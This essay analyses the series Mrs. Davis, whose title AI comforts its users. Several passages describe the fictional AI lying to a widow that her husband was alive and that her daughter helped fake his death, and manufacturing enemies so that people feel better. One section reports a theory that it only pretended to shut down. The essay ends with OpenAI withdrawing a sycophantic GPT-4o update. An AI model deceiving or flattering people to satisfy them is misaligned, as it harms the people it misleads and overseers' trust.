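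The old man with the piano supports Mrs. Davis. Leah Schnelbach recalls in Reactor that Simone offered to pray for him and then forgot. Mrs. Davis remembered, and left him to pick out his wife's piano himself. When Simone confesses that she never prayed, he hardly cares. Schnelbach also observes that Mrs. Davis rewards good behaviour immediately and publicly, while religious people have to wait for heaven.

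Peace and food would be much bigger achievements, if they are real. In the finale, in lines that Primetimer quotes, Simone tells Mrs. Davis that it tried to persuade people that famine, war and hardship were over, but that they never will be. She could mean that it has been hiding wars, or only that no peace lasts. Switching Mrs. Davis off would do far more harm if it actually keeps the peace than if it only talks about it.

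Mrs. Davis also keeps its promise to delete itself, even though billions of people want it to stay. Harris, the finale's director, told Den of Geek that Mrs. Davis had brought something into Simone's life that might not have been there otherwise.

### Monty's last trick

The usual complaint about Mrs. Davis is that people depend on it. The New Republic warns that users could lose their autonomy, "or any desire for it", and finds their contentment too easy. Schnelbach adds that users treat the few who don't use it with pity, contempt and suspicion. The most detailed account of harm, though, concerns Simone's parents.

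The sixth episode goes back three years, to when Monty decides that Mrs. Davis is killing magic by telling everyone how the tricks work. To save it, he plans a trick in which he survives a vat of acid. Mrs. Davis would give that secret away too, so he makes it his accomplice. He rigs a corpse to dissolve in his place and plans to burst out of a piano at his own funeral, as if back from the dead. When he sees how much Simone and Celeste are suffering, he backs out. He dies inside the piano, probably of a heart attack.

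Celeste smelled him at the funeral and found photographs a cash machine had taken of him days after he supposedly died. She was right that he had faked his death, but he had since died, and Simone had never helped him.

Monty's death was an accident, and Leisure Byte's *Mrs Davis Episode 8 Recap and Review* blames his pride. Mrs. Davis helped him plan the trick, but nothing suggests that it wanted him dead. Its behaviour afterwards is harder to defend, because it knew where he was and let his widow keep looking for him. When Simone asks, the proxy refuses to repeat the answer because it is "too fucked up", and Simone has to hear it for herself.

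Mrs. Davis also lied to Celeste about Simone's part in the trick. *Mrs. Davis Recap*, a Vulture review of the sixth episode that survives in an unofficial copy, explains that Mrs. Davis sometimes gives people an enemy because hating someone is easier than admitting a fault. When Simone was a child, she broke into her mother's workroom, where a crossbow injured her so badly that she needed a new liver. Anger at Simone spared Celeste from feeling guilty about the injury. Mrs. Davis gave Simone an enemy as well, by telling her that it had killed her father.

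This seems to me the worst thing it does to anyone in the series.

 It kept a mother and daughter apart for years, and did so to make them both feel better.

### A teacher and several mothers

Hernandez named the AI after a teacher who could be both tender and stern, and told Rotten Tomatoes that the writers wanted a female presence who was "benevolent and gave us a structure and care". Primetimer also finds the name maternal, because the AI is "Mrs." rather than "Miss". But a first-grade teacher expects her pupils to move on, while Mrs. Davis seems to prepare nobody for life without it, even after agreeing to delete itself.

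Hernandez told Connolly that mothers and daughters were a "North Star" for the series, an idea that grew out of the app's caretaking manner. Adventure stories have plenty of fathers and sons, she said, but "you don't really get to see Indiana Jones and his mother". Looper quotes her describing the Virgin Mary as another mother who feels responsible for her child's pain. Mary made the Grail from her dead son's skull to keep part of him with her, which trapped him in the restaurant.

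### The last conversation

After the Grail turns to dust, Simone tells Celeste what happened to Monty. Celeste needs to see for herself, so she breaks open the piano and finds his body. They then go to a diner Simone often visited as a child, where Celeste apologises for accusing her. Simone asks Celeste to proxy.

Mrs. Davis congratulates Simone on completing her quest, then points to the once-broken windmill behind them, which users keep turning with the exercise bike. It says it has made people feel better and given them a purpose. Simone accepts this but tells Mrs. Davis that its own mother, meaning Joy, didn't approve of it.

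They also argue about what mothers are for. Mrs. Davis suggests that a mother's essential purpose is "to protect from pain". Simone replies that nobody can avoid pain, and that a mother's job is to help when it comes. In Looper's summary, that means holding the child's hand, and apologising if she caused the pain. Celeste, who is speaking the AI's lines, has just apologised for causing Simone pain, so Simone's answer is meant for her too.

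Digital Trends' *Mrs. Davis season 1 ending, explained* quotes Simone telling Mrs. Davis, "You weren't made to care, you were made to satisfy." Mrs. Davis agrees to shut down. Den of Geek suggests that Mrs. Davis trusts its harshest critic to judge its usefulness fairly. Before shutting down, it asks Simone to rate her customer experience from one to five.

In Looper's *Mrs. Davis' Creators Were 'Terrified' Of This Simone & Celeste Scene*, Hernandez said that the series was always heading towards this scene and that the creators were "incredibly terrified" of it. They shot it twice. She wanted the decision to feel difficult, and she described Simone's message to the AI as thanks for what it had given people, followed by "we got this now".

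### Satisfying and caring

The Vulture essay *Mrs. Davis Wasn't Really About AI After All* treats Simone's verdict as the closest thing the series has to a thesis, but objects that a customer may not notice whether a gift comes from someone who cares or someone who only wants to satisfy them, because "you still got the thing!"

Celeste's case shows why it can matter. The lie satisfied her, but someone who cared about her would have told her that her husband was dead and stayed with her while she took it in, roughly as Simone does.

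Wiley's case complicates Simone's view of Mrs. Davis. The AI terrified him so that he would see his life was worth something, which hardly counts as customer satisfaction. It also gave the widower something that helped him bear his grief rather than shielding him from it, much as Simone says a mother should. Simone may be right about the original purpose of Joy's code but underrate what it became. Den of Geek leaves open whether Mrs. Davis had developed real empathy or was still running its old customer-service programming.

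Simone isn't strict about the truth either. To get her father's diving suit from Celeste, she repeats the AI's lie that she helped him. She also never tells her Mother Superior about the chicken wings, because she doesn't want to spoil the joy Mrs. Davis has brought her. That is kind, but it is also the sort of thing Mrs. Davis would do.

Simone at least gives up her own comfort before taking away everyone else's. With the Grail gone, she can never see Jay in person again. Gilpin told Connolly it would make sense for Simone to turn next to something else that gave her instant comfort, "like an AI". Gilpin compared Simone's position to "the first day out of rehab".

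### One nun and billions of users

People all over the world stare at blank phones, a car crashes, and someone abandons a shopping trolley in a car park. The sequence reminded Connolly of *The Leftovers*, in which millions of people vanish at once, but Hernandez said that she wrote it without Lindelof and had never seen his show. She had told /Film that she stopped watching it, so she may have seen a little.

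Nobody asks the users whether they want Mrs. Davis switched off. The Rotten Tomatoes synopsis describes Simone as fighting to liberate "a society that may not want to be freed", and her Mother Superior tells her how much good the AI does before she switches it off.

Simone's best defence is that users are poor judges of an AI that tells them what they want to hear, so a vote among them would mostly measure their satisfaction. Mrs. Davis also chose Simone and accepted her terms, but that doesn't replace the users' consent.

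Lindelof told the Los Angeles Times that Simone, a nun, was a way to have someone decide whether to leave Mrs. Davis on. He hoped she would turn it off, "because we need someone to do that for us". His hope closely resembles the wish behind the series. In lockdown, Hernandez had wanted an app to tell people what to do.

Connolly likens the shutdown to a daughter leaving the nest. The comparison is too generous to Simone, who also decides for every other user. Her argument about pain is a good reason for her to live without Mrs. Davis, but a weaker one for cutting off everyone else without warning. A gradual shutdown would have served her purpose and might have prevented the crash. Harris told Den of Geek that he doesn't know whether he agrees with her decision, and that he loves not knowing.

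### The windmill

In the last shot, the final cyclist has left and the windmill is still turning, just barely. The Cinemaholic suspects that Mrs. Davis only pretended to shut down and told Simone what she wanted to hear, as it had done with Celeste. Joy says Mrs. Davis was programmed to keep its word, but she wrote the code ten years earlier and hasn't followed what became of it.

Harris told Connolly that the windmill could have caught the breeze, which might be spiritual or just mechanical. The breeze is the likelier explanation, since wind is all a windmill needs to turn, and it fits Hernandez's "we got this now". Harris was more guarded with TVLine, saying that they had turned Mrs. Davis off but asking, "what does that even mean?" The question is fair because Joy made the code open source, so somebody could presumably start it again.

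### What Hernandez and Lindelof think of real technology

Hernandez worries about isolation and about the world coming to resemble the series, but she doesn't conclude that people should give up their devices. She told Johnston that a powerful device needs careful handling but can also "continue to make us better people". In *Mrs. Davis stars and creators explain what they think of artificial intelligence*, an Entertainment Weekly article that survives in an unofficial copy, she said "we all need help and guidance". Most of the cast told Johnston they would use Mrs. Davis if it existed.

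Lindelof worries more about manipulation. In the Los Angeles Times, he asked whether algorithms make our choices for us the way a magician forces a card, and said that social media companies harvest data to sell people ideas as well as products. He told Culturess that someone scrolling through a feed or playing Wordle is dealing with an algorithm, not a person. According to Entertainment Weekly, his opinion of AI has worsened since he worked on the series. But he told The Daily Beast that he would accept good therapy from a bot at $25 an hour if that was what he could afford, and then realised that the same logic threatened writers.

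In his Los Angeles Times column, Brian Merchant admires the series because its heroine refuses the technology outright. He calls Simone a Luddite, after the English workers who broke machines during the Industrial Revolution, and argues that those workers understood the machines well and objected to what particular ones did to their work and lives. He reports that both creators responded enthusiastically to the comparison, but he quotes only Lindelof on the Luddites.

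The comparison partly fits Simone, whose convent's jam business Mrs. Davis ruined. It fits Monty better because he was a craftsman whose trade the machine was destroying, though he ended up working with it.

Schnelbach reads the series differently, as showing that technology "is what you make of it", and points out that switching off Mrs. Davis doesn't cure anyone of loving technology. This reading is closer to what Hernandez has said. Merchant himself noticed people across the theatre turning on their phones within seconds of the premiere ending.

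### A flattering chatbot in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it was "overly flattering or agreeable". The company explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users, a mistake Simone would recognise from Mrs. Davis.
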